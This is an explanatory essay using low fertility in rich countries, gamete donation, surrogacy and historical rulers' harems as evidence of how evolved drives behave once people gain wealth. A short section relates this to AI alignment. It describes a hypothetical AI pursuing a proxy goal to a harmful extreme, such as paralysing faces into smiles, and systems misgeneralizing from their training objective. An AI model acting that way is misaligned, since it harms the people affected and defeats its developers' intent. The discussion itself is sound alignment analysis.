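# Low fertility in rich societies as evidence about what evolved drives do when people gain power and wealth

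## What is the argument from low fertility, and what background does it need?

Demographers use "fertility" to mean the number of children people have, not their biological capacity to have them. In almost every rich country, fertility is now below replacement level, the rate that keeps a population constant without migration, which is about 2.1 children per woman. This is odd from an evolutionary point of view, because natural selection shaped humans by favoring traits that left more descendants. People in rich countries have food, medicine and money that their ancestors lacked. They could raise far more children than their ancestors did, yet most have two or fewer. Daniel Vining put this puzzle to evolutionary biologists in 1986, and AI researchers later took an interest in it for different reasons.

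According to the argument from low fertility, natural selection favored reproduction and produced people who wanted sex, status, food and children. In ancestral conditions, acting on those wants led to many descendants, but once people became rich, it no longer did. The argument concludes that a process that rewards one thing can produce minds that care about other things, and that the gap may stay hidden until those minds have power. A calmer reading of the same facts is that people with money and contraception didn't pursue their evolved drives to extremes. They had small families and made time for other interests, such as gardening, rather than having as many children as possible or devoting their lives to sex.

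### Current fertility rates

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if current birth rates at each age held. Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026), in *Births*, give provisional American rates for 2025 by five-year age group, including 52.2 births per 1,000 women aged 20 to 24, 85.6 at 25 to 29, and 96.2 at 30 to 34. The rates for all the groups add up to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each group, so a thousand women would have 1,574 children, or 1.57 each. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, reached the same figure from the same data. Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues, in *Births*, give a final 2024 rate of 1.60, which was already a record low.

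Other rich countries have even lower rates. Germany's was 1.32 in 2025, the lowest since 1997 (Statistisches Bundesamt, *Zusammengefasste Geburtenziffer sinkt im Jahr 2025 auf 1,32 Kinder je Frau*). Japan's health ministry reported a record low of 1.14 for the same year (Japan Herald, *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*). The European Union's latest rate is 1.34, for 2024, and it has not risen above 1.57 in twenty years (The Brussels Times, *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge*, 2026). South Korea's rate is lower but has been rising. Ministry data put it at 0.80 in 2025, up 0.05 from the year before (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026), and it reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, after 27 straight months of rising births (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month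 growth on record*, 2026).

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that humanity probably fell below replacement that year for the first time in history, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. This is the researchers' estimate, not an official count.

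National fertility rates can mislead us about human motives in two ways. First, when women postpone having children, the total fertility rate temporarily falls below the number they will eventually have. American women are postponing births. Hamilton and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2025 the birth rate fell at ages 20 to 24 and rose at ages 30 to 39. Second, cost may keep people from having as many children as they want. A mother in Vermont told NPR, in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026), that the cost of raising a child had convinced her to stop at one. When people have fewer children than they want because they can't afford more, we learn about the cost of housing and daycare but little about evolved drives. The argument therefore relies on wealthy people, who can afford another child, and national averages are only its starting point.

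### What selection rewards and what people want

In natural selection, individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and traits that lead to more offspring become more common. Nobody intends this result, but we can still speak of an outer objective, meaning the standard by which a selection or training process keeps or discards what it produces. For natural selection, that standard is fitness.

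The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, adopts the biologist Alan Grafen's definition of fitness as the number of offspring that a given design of animal will produce on average. Fitness in this sense is a property of the design and differs from an individual's actual number of children. If lightning kills a healthy man at twenty, his design was still no worse than his brother's. Inclusive fitness extends the count to kin, weighted by relatedness. A full sister shares, on average, half of one's variable genes, so helping her raise two additional children counts as much as raising one more of one's own. Biologists also use other measures, and the verdict on humanity depends partly on which measure one picks.

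An adaptation is a feature that exists because it raised fitness in past environments. Symons wrote his paper to distinguish this from whether a feature is adaptive now, because colleagues were drawing conclusions about the human mind from counts of people's offspring. The taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today. Fever may be an adaptation against infection even if the animals with the highest fevers leave the fewest young because they were the sickest. Conversely, people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but humans have no adaptation for detecting trucks. A count of children therefore cannot establish what people's drives are without some knowledge of what those people could have done and what they thought they were doing.

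To explain why selection did not build people who simply want genetic success, Symons draws on the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby. They argued in 1987 that no brain could run on a general rule such as "maximize the number of offspring you rear". A brain with only that rule would be like a chess program with only the instruction to win. The instruction is correct but useless, because the hard part of chess is knowing which moves lead to winning. Real minds need particular mechanisms for particular problems, such as whom to court, what to eat, and whom to trust. Tooby and Cosmides later described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness.

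The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a historical version of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Brains learned from rewards long before any animal could plan. An animal cannot work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer, but genes that made fat taste good led it to eat fat anyway. The reward was closely tied to behavior and only distantly to reproduction. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. This took a small addition to the existing brain, whereas replacing all the rewards with one explicit wish for descendants would have meant rebuilding it. It would also have required knowledge that nobody had, since the idea of natural selection is less than two centuries old and inclusive fitness is a much newer idea.

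The things people want are therefore proxies. A proxy is something a creature or system pursues that went along with the outer objective in the past but won't necessarily keep doing so. Sex is the clearest example. It used to lead to children, but people find it pleasant whether or not it will.

Cosmides and Tooby held that a general fitness maximizer is impossible even in theory, but Yudkowsky thinks one is possible. In his view, an agent that valued only descendants, and knew enough, would eat because it understood that starving creatures do not reproduce, but natural selection had no short path to such an agent. If the impossibility claim is right, the human case shows what any process must produce, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, it shows what one slow, unintelligent process produced, and a process with more knowledge available might produce something else. Yudkowsky's weaker claim is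 enough to explain human beings. The chess comparison does not really establish the impossibility claim, since a chess program can combine the goal of winning with a great deal of knowledge about how to win.

Someone might still reply that people do maximize their expected fitness, but that modern conditions have made their expectations wrong, much as a chess computer can lose even though it selects its moves to win. But this kind of theory can explain any behavior, even suicide, by blaming the expectations. It also fits badly with what people know. Symons observes that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have many fewer children than they could, and that they know they could have more because they have all met some couple of ordinary means with a very large family. They have small families because they don't want more children, not because they are mistaken about how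 many they could have.

Symons also warns about the word "failure". One of his opponents had described maladaptive behavior in new environments as "off track", and Symons objected that there is no track. Humans are not designed with the aim of maximizing fitness, and no designer had that aim for them. Saying that humans fail at selection's objective therefore compares them with a standard nobody set. A trained AI system is different because people wanted something from it and can be disappointed.

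### Edge instantiation, gradient descent and the interest of AI researchers

Edge instantiation means satisfying a goal in an extreme form that scores highly but that its author did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. The problem is fairly general, because if a score keeps rising with one quantity and nothing else counts, the best option always lies at the edge of what is possible. More power moves that edge outward, so an AI that told jokes when it was weak may paralyze faces once it is able to.

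Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It reduces the network's measured error by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the network does. At each step, a program calculates which way to change each parameter to lower the error, then changes them all slightly. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the step size. The procedure keeps whatever lowers the error on the training examples, but it does not give the network the goal of lowering the error.

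AI researchers took up the human case because AI training resembles natural selection. Both processes keep what scores well, regardless of the motives behind it. For a long time humans were also the only example of a mind produced by such a process that could plan across many subjects, and they now live in conditions very unlike the ones that shaped them. Researchers worry about misgeneralization, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues something other than the outer objective. A person using a condom looks like an example of this. Alignment writers have drawn on the comparison since Yudkowsky's early essays, but they disagree about its lesson. Nate Soares, for example, reads the human record as a warning, while others find it reassuring that human drives have stayed so moderate.

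### Three hypotheses about wealthy people

Suppose a person has as much money as anyone could use. What they do next depends on what drives them, and there are at least three possibilities.

People who gain wealth and power may pursue genetic success itself. In that case, they would have as many children as they could raise to adulthood with good prospects, pay for any medical help that increased the number, and use contraception only to space births or to concentrate resources on the children they already had. They would not necessarily have as many babies as possible, because fewer, better-provided children might leave more grandchildren. But they would care which family size left the most descendants, and would change their plans if someone showed them a better option.

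They may instead push one proxy to an extreme, and the effect on the birth rate depends greatly on which one. A person with a limitless desire for babies would have an enormous number of them, perhaps with little thought for how they turned out. A person with a limitless desire for sex would arrange a life around it and might have no children. A person with a limitless desire for status might spend every working hour pursuing it and have no time left for a family. Something like this happens when a new stimulus acts on an old drive. Symons cites the anthropologist Robert Bailey on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest, some of whom would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back the same day for tobacco and cannabis that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and among Efe men wealth is associated with obtaining wives.

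People may instead follow a mixture of bounded drives. They would want some children, some sex, some status among their friends, good food and time to themselves, and would stop adding to any one when the others began to suffer. This predicts small or medium-sized families and a varied life.

A "bounded" desire for children, though, can mean either that each further child matters less than the one before or that the desire is satiable, weakening or stopping once a certain amount has been obtained. The two imply different family sizes for the very rich. Let a person's satisfaction be a·log(n) + b·log(y), where n is the number of children, y is everything else that money buys, and a and b are the weights on each. If a child costs p and total wealth is W, the best choice is n = aW / ((a + b)p). Each further child adds less satisfaction, but someone with ten times the wealth still has ten times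 the children if p stays the same. Diminishing returns therefore do not keep families small unless the desire is also satiable or the cost of a child rises with the parents' wealth, in time if not in money.

People use the case to answer two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether humans adopted the outer objective. Small families among people who know they could afford large ones are strong evidence that humans did not, because the pursuit of genetic success is the only one of the three hypotheses that has real difficulty explaining them. The second question is whether people pursue any proxy without limit. If they do not, the human case is one of graceful failure, which means falling short of the outer objective without pushing any proxy to a destructive extreme. Small families are much weaker evidence on this question. They rule out a limitless appetite for babies, but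 a man might also have only one child because he works a hundred hours a week for money and rank. To distinguish him from someone with a mixture of bounded drives, we need to look at what wealthy people do with the time and money they do not spend on children.

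## How many children could a wealthy person have today?

A rich man today could father well over a hundred children, and a rich woman could probably have ten or twenty if other women carried most of them. The ways of having this many children differ in price, legality, and how many other people have to cooperate.

### Sperm donation

Donating sperm looks like the cheapest way for a man to have children. The recipient carries and raises the child and usually pays for the treatment, and the donor is paid. The Danish company Cryos, which runs the world's largest sperm bank, paid donors about €65 to €70 per usable sample in 2018 and 2019. People who argue that humans do not pursue genetic success often cite this payment, because a man who wanted descendants above all else should be paying the bank.

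A sperm bank would first have to accept him as a donor. *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men* (Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, 2023) covers everyone who applied to Cryos in Denmark and the United States in those two years. Applicants filled in an online form and gave a semen sample, which the bank froze and thawed to see how many sperm survived. Those who passed answered a long medical questionnaire, and the few who remained had an interview, a physical examination, and genetic and infection tests. The bank ended up with usable samples from 444 men, or 3.79 percent of applicants. The rate was 6.53 percent in Denmark and 1.03 percent in the United States. Screening removed many of the others, but 54.91 percent of all applicants dropped out, for instance by withdrawing or missing an appointment.

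Once they accept a donor, American sperm banks typically want one or two samples a week for six months to a year, and ask him to abstain from sex for two or three days before each, according to accounts collected in *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, an essay that recommends donating as a form of charity. This costs a wealthy man little money, but it is awkward if he is also looking for a partner or trying to have a baby with one.

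Most European countries limit the number of children or families per sperm donor. A July 2026 position paper from ESHRE, the European society for reproductive medicine, lists limits of one child in Malta and Cyprus, ten children in France, ten families in the United Kingdom and twelve families in Denmark. But banks export sperm, and no international limit exists. European Sperm Bank's *Family limit options* gives the company's worldwide cap as 75 families per donor and its average as 25. Cryos aims for 25 to 50 families per donor, according to PET's *Sperm donated in UK may be used to make many families worldwide*. ESHRE wants the European Union to impose a cap of 50 families and lower it over time to 15 or fewer. Clinics do not always obey existing limits. In Belgium, where the limit is six families, 39 women had 53 children from a single Danish donor, according to The Brussels Times' *Another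 53 children in Belgium conceived with sperm from Danish donor* (2026).

Men who are accepted as sperm donors find plenty of demand. Births from donor sperm in the UK tripled in thirteen years, according to PET's *Just four percent of sperm donor applicants become donors*, and half of the donor sperm used there comes from abroad. A Council of the EU paper cites one Danish sperm bank's estimate that the bank has helped create over 85,000 children.

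### The expected number of children for an applicant

An average applicant's expected number of children is his chance of acceptance times the number of families per donor times the number of children per family. European Sperm Bank approves 3 to 5 percent of candidates, according to CNE's *EU states push for cap on cross-border sperm donation*, and its donors help 25 families on average. The Belgian figures, which come from one donor in one country, give 53/39, or about 1.36 children per family. An accepted donor therefore has about 25 × 1.36 = 34 children, and an average applicant can expect between 0.03 × 34 = 1.0 and 0.05 × 34 = 1.7. With Cryos's acceptance rates instead, the expected number is 1.3 overall, 2.2 in Denmark and 0.35 in the United States. Individual outcomes are far from these averages, since about four applicants in a hundred have dozens of children each and the rest have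 none through donation.

But the average applicant probably gives up, and a man determined to have descendants would not. We can estimate his chances from the stage-by-stage counts that Pacey and Pennings's team published. If we leave out everyone who dropped out at each stage and multiply the pass rates of the rest, about 14 percent get through, which gives an expected 4.7 children. This assumes that the men who quit would have passed as often as the men who stayed. Some probably quit because they could tell from the questionnaire that they would fail, so the true figure is likely lower.

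Sperm donation is therefore not open to all men, since even a determined applicant has perhaps one chance in seven of being accepted. But applying usually takes little time, because most rejections come early, and the expected gain of one to four children is very large next to the American total fertility rate of 1.57. A man who cared mainly about descendants would apply, yet hardly anyone does. In *Understanding the Reasons Why Men and Women Do Not Donate Gametes*, Whyte, Chan and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,035 Australians and found eight who had ever donated sperm or eggs.

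The calculation also applies only to an individual man, not to all men at once. Britain registered about 800 new sperm donors a year in the late 2010s, according to *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020*, a report from the HFEA, the country's fertility regulator. If a million men applied, the number of women wanting donor sperm would stay the same, so each applicant would have far fewer children on average. Sperm donation can therefore show what individual men want, but not that a whole population of men is passing up dozens of children each.

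A man whom sperm banks reject can still look for recipients himself. Willows (2026), in *Risk Assessment*, describes the growing use of informal sperm donation, which people arrange privately, often online. No bank screens the donor, and nothing reliably limits how many children he can father. Some countries forbid informal donation, and in others the donor may be the child's legal father.

### Egg donation, surrogacy and large families

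Women who donate eggs earn more than sperm donors and have far fewer genetic children. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* (Pacey, Lassen and colleagues, 2026) examined applications to the Cryos egg bank in Florida over the same two years. About half of the applicants failed the first check, which covered things like age (18 to 30) and weight, and 61 women, or 2.5 percent, had eggs frozen for use. A donor received $5,000 or $5,500 per donation and could donate up to six times. Each donation went to one recipient or possibly two. If every donor gave six times and every recipient had one child, each donor would have six to twelve genetic children, and the average across all applicants would be 0.15 to 0.3. The real numbers are lower because many treatments fail. Each donation also requires hormone treatment and a surgical procedure.

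A rich woman has little reason to go through a bank, because she can pay surrogates to carry her own embryos. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that foreign clients pay up to $200,000 per child in the United States. A woman is limited by her supply of eggs. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* quotes an estimate that a woman in her mid-thirties needs about twenty frozen eggs to be reasonably sure of one pregnancy, and mentions a woman who spent nearly $50,000 to freeze seventy. At that rate, ten children would take two hundred eggs, which would cost about $140,000 to freeze, before the surrogates' fees. A woman who froze her eggs in her twenties would need fewer. A man can buy donated eggs, so his limits are money, the number of willing surrogates, and what agencies and judges will allow.

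Surrogacy laws vary widely, but someone rich enough can live where the rules suit them. Many American states permit paid surrogacy and set no maximum number of children, while most European countries prohibit it. Italians who arrange surrogacy anywhere in the world face up to two years in prison and a fine of €1 million, according to EuroFertile's *Fertility Law Changes in Europe*.

Having several partners raises the number of children a person can have much more for men than for women, because a woman can carry only one pregnancy at a time. A man who has four children with each of four women has sixteen, whether he is with the women in turn or all at once. Unlike rulers with harems, he generally cannot marry more than one woman at a time in a rich country, but the law does not forbid him to have the children. He owes support for each child, and courts often set the amount partly by his income.

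A couple could have nine children without a fertility clinic or a surrogate if the woman had her first at 25 and another every two years until she was 41. Few couples could look after nine children unaided, but a rich couple can hire nannies, tutors and drivers. If a child costs $45,000 a year for eighteen years, or about $800,000, and a surrogate adds $200,000, someone with $20 million could have about twenty children. Even at $200,000 a year per child, a billionaire could pay for more than 250. The number of pregnancies and the parents' own attention would limit the size of the family long before money did.

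### What donors say they want

Sperm and egg donors seldom say they donate to have descendants. In *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors*, Lou, Bollerup and colleagues (2023) interviewed men more than ten years after they had donated, and the men spoke of money, convenience and helping others. In *Psychological Experiences and Motivations of Oocyte Donors in Spain*, 95 percent of egg donors reported wanting to help other women and 61 percent mentioned money. In *Motivational stimuli to donate sperm among non-donor students*, students who had never donated rated possible incentives on a scale from 1 to 5. Money scored 3.8, helping others 3.4 and passing on their genes 2.3, the lowest of all the motives listed.

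These answers may be partly for show, since wanting to help a couple sounds better than wanting more descendants. In interviews reported in *Acceptance and rejection of "morally challenging" behaviour in online sperm donation communities*, recipients of informal donation felt that many of the men online were after sex, and some men lost interest when the women insisted on artificial insemination. A man who wanted descendants would have had no reason to lose interest, because artificial insemination could also give him children.

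Some men want to pass on their genes. In *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, Thirup, Skytte and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Danes whom the sperm bank Cryos had turned down, and nine gave this as a primary motive. Several had nearly given up hope of having children of their own. One thought it would be interesting if a biological heir came looking for him one day, and a red-haired man felt a duty to keep red hair from dying out. Men who agree to discuss their rejection are probably the ones who cared most, so the share among donors in general is likely lower. The study is still the best evidence that some ordinary people want something close to genetic success. But the men seem to have wanted a connection, or some trace of themselves in the world, and none of those quoted talked about how many descendants he would have.

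Sperm donors' attitudes to limits are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. ESHRE cites a 2020 survey of 233 active donors in Denmark and the United States in which 48.5 percent either accepted more than a hundred offspring or thought that the number did not matter, while 18.8 percent preferred ten or fewer. Anyone pursuing genetic success would object to every limit, whereas about half of these men were merely willing to have very large numbers of offspring and did not necessarily seek them.

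### People with very many children

The best-known recent donor is Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who gave sperm to clinics in several countries and to women he met online. In 2023, when he had at least 550 children, a Dutch court ordered him to stop donating and found that he had misled parents about the number. He said he wanted to help people who could not otherwise have a family, but that motive explains his first few dozen children better than it explains why he lied in order to continue. Meijer may well have had a limitless desire for babies, or for being the father of a great many children, and he behaved much as someone pursuing genetic success would. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* mentions two earlier donors: Bertold Wiesner, who ran a London clinic and may have fathered between 300 and 600 of its patients' children, and Ed Houben, a private donor who put his own total at about 136.

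Pavel Durov, the billionaire founder of the messaging service Telegram, has about a hundred children from donated sperm (Stadtmauer 2026, *The Dutchman with 550 kids, Telegram's founder with 100*). When he announced the figure in 2024, he said he had begun donating to help a friend, and the head of a clinic had then told him that good donors were scarce and that he had a civic duty to continue. He also wanted to reduce the stigma around donation. In 2025 he said these children would share his fortune equally with the six he had with partners. This suggests that he values the genetic tie for its own sake, because few donors leave anything to children they have never met. But he had stopped donating years before, and he could have paid for thousands of surrogate births.

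Elon Musk had at least fourteen known children with four women by 2025. He has said for years that falling birth rates endanger civilization, and has joked that he is doing his part. Other people's babies would serve that purpose just as well, so his stated reason doesn't fully explain why he has so many himself. He may also like having children. Fourteen is a large family by modern standards, but it is a tiny fraction of the number the richest man in the world could afford, and he has spent most of his time and money on rockets, cars and AI.

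Surrogacy clients have been more explicit about numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xu Bo, a Chinese video-game billionaire, told a Los Angeles court in 2023 that he hoped for about twenty American-born children, preferably boys, to take over his business. The judge refused his request for parental rights over several unborn children. His company has since said that he has a little over a hundred children. Another client had ten daughters and reportedly hoped that they would marry world leaders. In 2025, the authorities in Arcadia, California, took 21 children into care from a couple who said they had wanted a large family. Most of the children had been born to surrogates within a few years. In 2014, police discovered that Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a Japanese billionaire, had at least sixteen children by surrogates, most of them in Thailand. The founder of a clinic he used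 said that Shigeta wanted ten to fifteen babies a year for the rest of his life, and thought that a big enough family could help him win elections.

Xu and the father of the ten daughters wanted children to inherit a company, marry well or carry on a name. These are desires for status and dynasty. A preference for sons also fits poorly with a simple wish for descendants, although in some societies rich sons did leave more grandchildren than rich daughters. Shigeta comes closer to wanting a large number of children for its own sake. It is hard to be sure of anyone's motives from newspaper reports, but none of these people is on record as asking which plan would leave the most grandchildren, as someone pursuing genetic success would.

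### Novelty, stigma and separation from the child

Someone who believes people do want genetic success could argue that donation is a bad test of it, because clinics are new, donating is embarrassing, and the donor never raises the child. Whyte and colleagues' survey is relevant to these objections because they asked the 1,027 people who had never donated to explain why in their own words. They recruited a young sample through Facebook, with a mean age of 28, and Australian law forbids paying donors.

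About a third of the men and slightly more of the women had never considered donating sperm or eggs. Novelty may well explain that, but people adopt new things quickly when they serve an existing desire. Would-be parents who need donor sperm or eggs have taken up the technology eagerly and at great expense, while clinics have to recruit and pay donors. If novelty is the whole explanation, people have particular desires suited to older conditions and no general wish for descendants that would prompt them to look for new ways of having them.

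Stigma explains less of the reluctance to donate. Only 9 percent of the men and 3 percent of the women mentioned social norms, though people may be reluctant to admit that they fear what others think. For a cleaner test, Emond and Scheib (1998), in *Why not donate sperm*, asked one group of men whether they would donate sperm for research and another whether they would donate it for reproduction. 67 percent agreed to donate for research, but only 24 percent for reproduction. Producing the sample is equally embarrassing in both cases, so the difference came from the prospect of children, which put the men off but would have been the main attraction for a man who wanted descendants. If fear of disapproval does keep some men away, their concern for their standing outweighs any wish for more offspring.

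Separation from the child is the best-supported explanation for refusing to donate. In Emond and Scheib's study, the reason men chose most often for refusing was the thought of having children they might never meet. Some of the Australians feared that a child of theirs might grow up without love, and others would give eggs or sperm to a sister or a friend but not to a stranger. These objections make sense if people want to bring up children they know and see them do well, but they make little sense genetically, because a stranger's donor-conceived child carries as many of the donor's genes as a sister's would, and its parents have usually gone to great trouble to have it.

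That explanation accounts for the unused sperm banks but not for the small families of the rich. A couple with $20 million who want to raise their own children can have six or eight with the help of three nannies, without using a donor or a clinic, but such couples nearly always have far fewer.

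## Did rulers with great power have as many children as they could?

Before contraception, high-ranking men had more children than other men on average, and some kings and emperors had hundreds. But even the most prolific rulers did things that make little sense for a man who wanted as many descendants as possible. Their large families therefore don't show that powerful people pursued genetic success until contraception or modern culture changed their habits.

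### Despots and their harems

The anthropologist Laura Betzig, in *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), made the best-known case that men use power to have more children. She studied accounts of how people settled disputes in more than a hundred societies, and measured despotism by how one-sided the outcomes were. In the most despotic societies, a ruler could have a subject killed for any reason with impunity. The more despotic the society, the more women its most powerful men kept. Betzig had already compared one-sided disputes, levels of government and polygyny in a 1982 article, and she thought the pattern supported Darwin's theory.

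Rulers of early states had the largest harems. Kings in Mesopotamia, Egypt, India and China reportedly collected thousands of women and had eunuchs guard them. According to Matt Ridley's *The Red Queen*, as quoted by the forum user Houshalter, the Inca emperor Atahualpa kept 1,500 women in each of many "houses of virgins". Great lords had more than 700, the head of a province of 100,000 people could have twenty, and an official in charge of 500 people could have twelve. The Incas left no written records, so these figures depend on accounts from after the Spanish conquest. The lower figures are legal allowances, and some officials may have had fewer women than the law allowed.

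Rulers got these women by force. Kuznicki (2019) argues in *Politics as an Extension of the Harem* that some men's reproductive success in early history came from severely oppressing women and low-status men, and that political power began with this oppression.

But more advanced states did not always have larger harems. Nielsen (2003), in *The Ecological-Evolutionary Typology of Human Societies and the Evolution of Social Inequality*, sorted societies by their technology. Class divisions became steadily more common, from 22 percent of hunter-gatherer societies to 86 percent of those that farmed with plows. Inequality among men in access to women instead peaked in societies that worked metal but had no plow. It was lower in plow-farming societies, even though these were much more likely to be states. Rulers there had more wealth and more subjects, so something other than a lack of power was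 limiting the size of harems.

Betzig's comparison is also about women, and a man with ten times as many women does not necessarily have ten times as many children. To find out how many children rulers had, we have to look at individual cases.

### Moulay Ismail and Fath-Ali Shah

Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, is the usual example. Guinness World Records has credited him with 888 children (Oberzaucher and Grammer, 2014, *The Case of Moulay Ismael*). The best source is Dominique Busnot, a French envoy who visited in 1704 and reported 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Busnot also wrote that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth. Another Guinness figure, also from Busnot, is 525 sons and 342 daughters by 1703 (Saadat, 2024, *The offspring sex ratio at birth*). These reports are hard to reconcile, because if the concubines' daughters were killed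 at birth, the four wives would have had to bear all 342 daughters, which is impossible.

In the 1990s, Dorothy Einon argued that the total was biologically unlikely. She assumed, among other things, that a woman can conceive only 12.5 percent of the time. R. G. Gould replied that sperm survive about twice as long as she had assumed. Oberzaucher and Grammer tried to settle the question with a computer simulation. They started with the 600 sons Busnot reported and added the expected number of daughters, for a total of 1,171 children in the 32 years between the emperor's accession at 25 and Busnot's visit.

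Oberzaucher and Grammer's program gave each of the 504 women a random day in her menstrual cycle. Each time the simulated emperor had sex with one of them, her chance of conceiving depended on that day, and a woman who conceived left the pool for 18 months of pregnancy and nursing. They then added complications such as a taboo on sex during menstruation, miscarriages, child deaths, the aging of sperm, and a tendency for the emperor to find women more attractive when they were fertile. They ran the simulations with three published models of how the chance of conception varies over the cycle.

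| Model of conception | Acts of sex per day needed for 1,171 children | Average number of children from one act per day | Harem size beyond which more women add no children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox-Weinberg | 1.43 | 356 to 805 | about 70 |
| Barrett-Marshall | 1.63 | 309 to 713 | 65 |
| Jöchle | 0.83 | 654 to 1,387 | 110 |

The ranges in the third column depend on which complications the program included. Sex once a day was enough for 1,171 children only under Jöchle's model. Jöchle used data on pregnancies from rape and on German soldiers' wives whose husbands visited briefly between fronts in the world wars, and concluded that rare sex and strong emotion might trigger ovulation. Oberzaucher and Grammer think that the concubines' situation was similar, but this is speculative. Under the other two models, the emperor needed sex about 1.5 times a day for 32 years, including the years he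 spent at war. Busnot's number is therefore possible, but the simulation can't establish whether it is true. Several hundred children is plausible under all three models.

The last column is more informative about motives. Once a man has a fertile partner available every day, his own time and stamina limit the number of his children, and more women would not increase it. Oberzaucher and Grammer estimated that a man reaches this point with 65 to 110 women. The curves they fitted to their results peak at about 130 to 150 women, but Moulay Ismail had more than three times that many.

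Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Persia from 1797 to 1834, had even fewer children per wife. Saadat collected reports that he had between 300 and 1,000 wives, and one court historian listed 157 of them. The historians give him 260 children, which is 1.7 for each wife on the list, or less than one each if he had 300 wives. He outlived 159 of the children, which was about normal for Persia at the time. A European doctor who worked there later in the century thought a family could expect at most two out of six children to survive.

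### The Genghis Khan lineage

The most famous evidence about a ruler's descendants is genetic. A father passes his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, so men who share a recent male-line ancestor have nearly identical Y chromosomes. In *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols*, Zerjal, Xue and colleagues (2003) examined 2,123 Asian men and found a cluster of closely related Y chromosomes in 16 populations between the Pacific and the Caspian Sea. About 8 percent of men in the region carried a chromosome from this cluster, which would be about 16 million men, or one in 200 worldwide. Zerjal's team estimated from the few mutations separating these chromosomes that the men's common ancestor had lived about a thousand years ago, probably in Mongolia.

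Zerjal and colleagues calculated that the lineage could not have spread so fast by chance, and proposed that Genghis Khan and his male relatives spread it. Its range closely matched his empire at his death, except for the Hazaras of Pakistan, many of whom consider themselves his direct descendants.

Even if Zerjal's team was right, we would learn little about how many children Genghis Khan himself had. The lineage's share of the population had to grow about 36% per generation for 34 generations, or roughly 35,000-fold in total. This could happen if men in the lineage had about a third more surviving sons than their neighbors for a thousand years, without any of them having hundreds. The team thought the long-lasting dynasty may have mattered as much as the conquests, since Genghis Khan's male-line descendants ruled large parts of Asia for centuries.

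Later research has weakened the link to Genghis Khan. In 2018, Lan-Hai Wei and colleagues studied more than 18,000 men and dated the lineage's origin to about 2,500 years ago, as the anthropologist John Hawks recounts in *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde*. If that is right, many ordinary Mongols already carried the lineage when the conquests began, and they spread it as they settled across Asia.

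Askapuli and colleagues (2026), in *Genomes of the Golden Horde Elites*, then analyzed DNA from medieval tombs in Kazakhstan, in a part of the empire that the descendants of Genghis Khan's eldest son ruled. All three men they tested belonged to the lineage, which fits the original proposal. But their branch of it is uncommon today, according to UW–Madison's *DNA analysis provides insight into Mongol Empire's genetics*. Live Science's *Far fewer people are related to Genghis Khan than previously assumed* bases its title on this finding, but the claim follows only if the men in the tombs were his male-line relatives. Nobody has found his grave or identified the remains of any of his sons or grandsons, so his Y chromosome is still unknown.

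### Status and children outside royal courts

Emperors are a tiny and unusual group, so it helps to know how well status predicted children for men in general. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. It counted strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as status, and measured reproductive success in several ways, including numbers of wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19, so men with higher status tended to have more reproductive success, but status accounted for under 4 percent of the variation. The correlation for other male primates was 0.80, though it relates rank to mating alone, which somewhat exaggerates the difference from humans.

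The correlation was 0.18 among both foragers and settled farmers, even though farmers can accumulate far more wealth. High-status men had more children mainly because they had more sexual partners and more births. Lower child mortality contributed much less. This fits the idea that a drive for status spread because it helped men get mates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi point out that a single correlation for a whole society may miss what happens at the very top.

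*Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) compared 90 human societies with 49 other mammal species. Its inequality index is zero when births vary only as much as they would by chance if everyone had the same odds, and it rises as births are concentrated among fewer individuals. Men's reproduction was less unequal than that of males in most other mammals, though still within the mammalian range. More than 80 percent of societies allow a man several wives, but in most of them the majority of men have only one. Among foragers, about 14 percent of married men have more than one wife.

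Ross and colleagues also note that rich men often marry far fewer wives than they could apparently afford. This apparent restraint may have reduced their number of descendants only slightly. A father can divide his land or herd among only so many children, so if he has children with a second wife, fewer of the first wife's children may survive. Men who wanted only genetic success might therefore also have stopped at two or three wives. The argument is weaker for an emperor, who could easily feed several hundred children.

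### Rulers who had few children

Many rulers had far fewer children than they could have. The Hongzhi Emperor of China could have had as many concubines as he liked, but he lived with one wife and had only a few children. Frederick the Great of Prussia had none, and Elizabeth I of England never married or had children. Popes ruled much of central Italy while officially celibate, though Alexander VI had several children. In later centuries, some European aristocrats deliberately limited their families well before the general population did.

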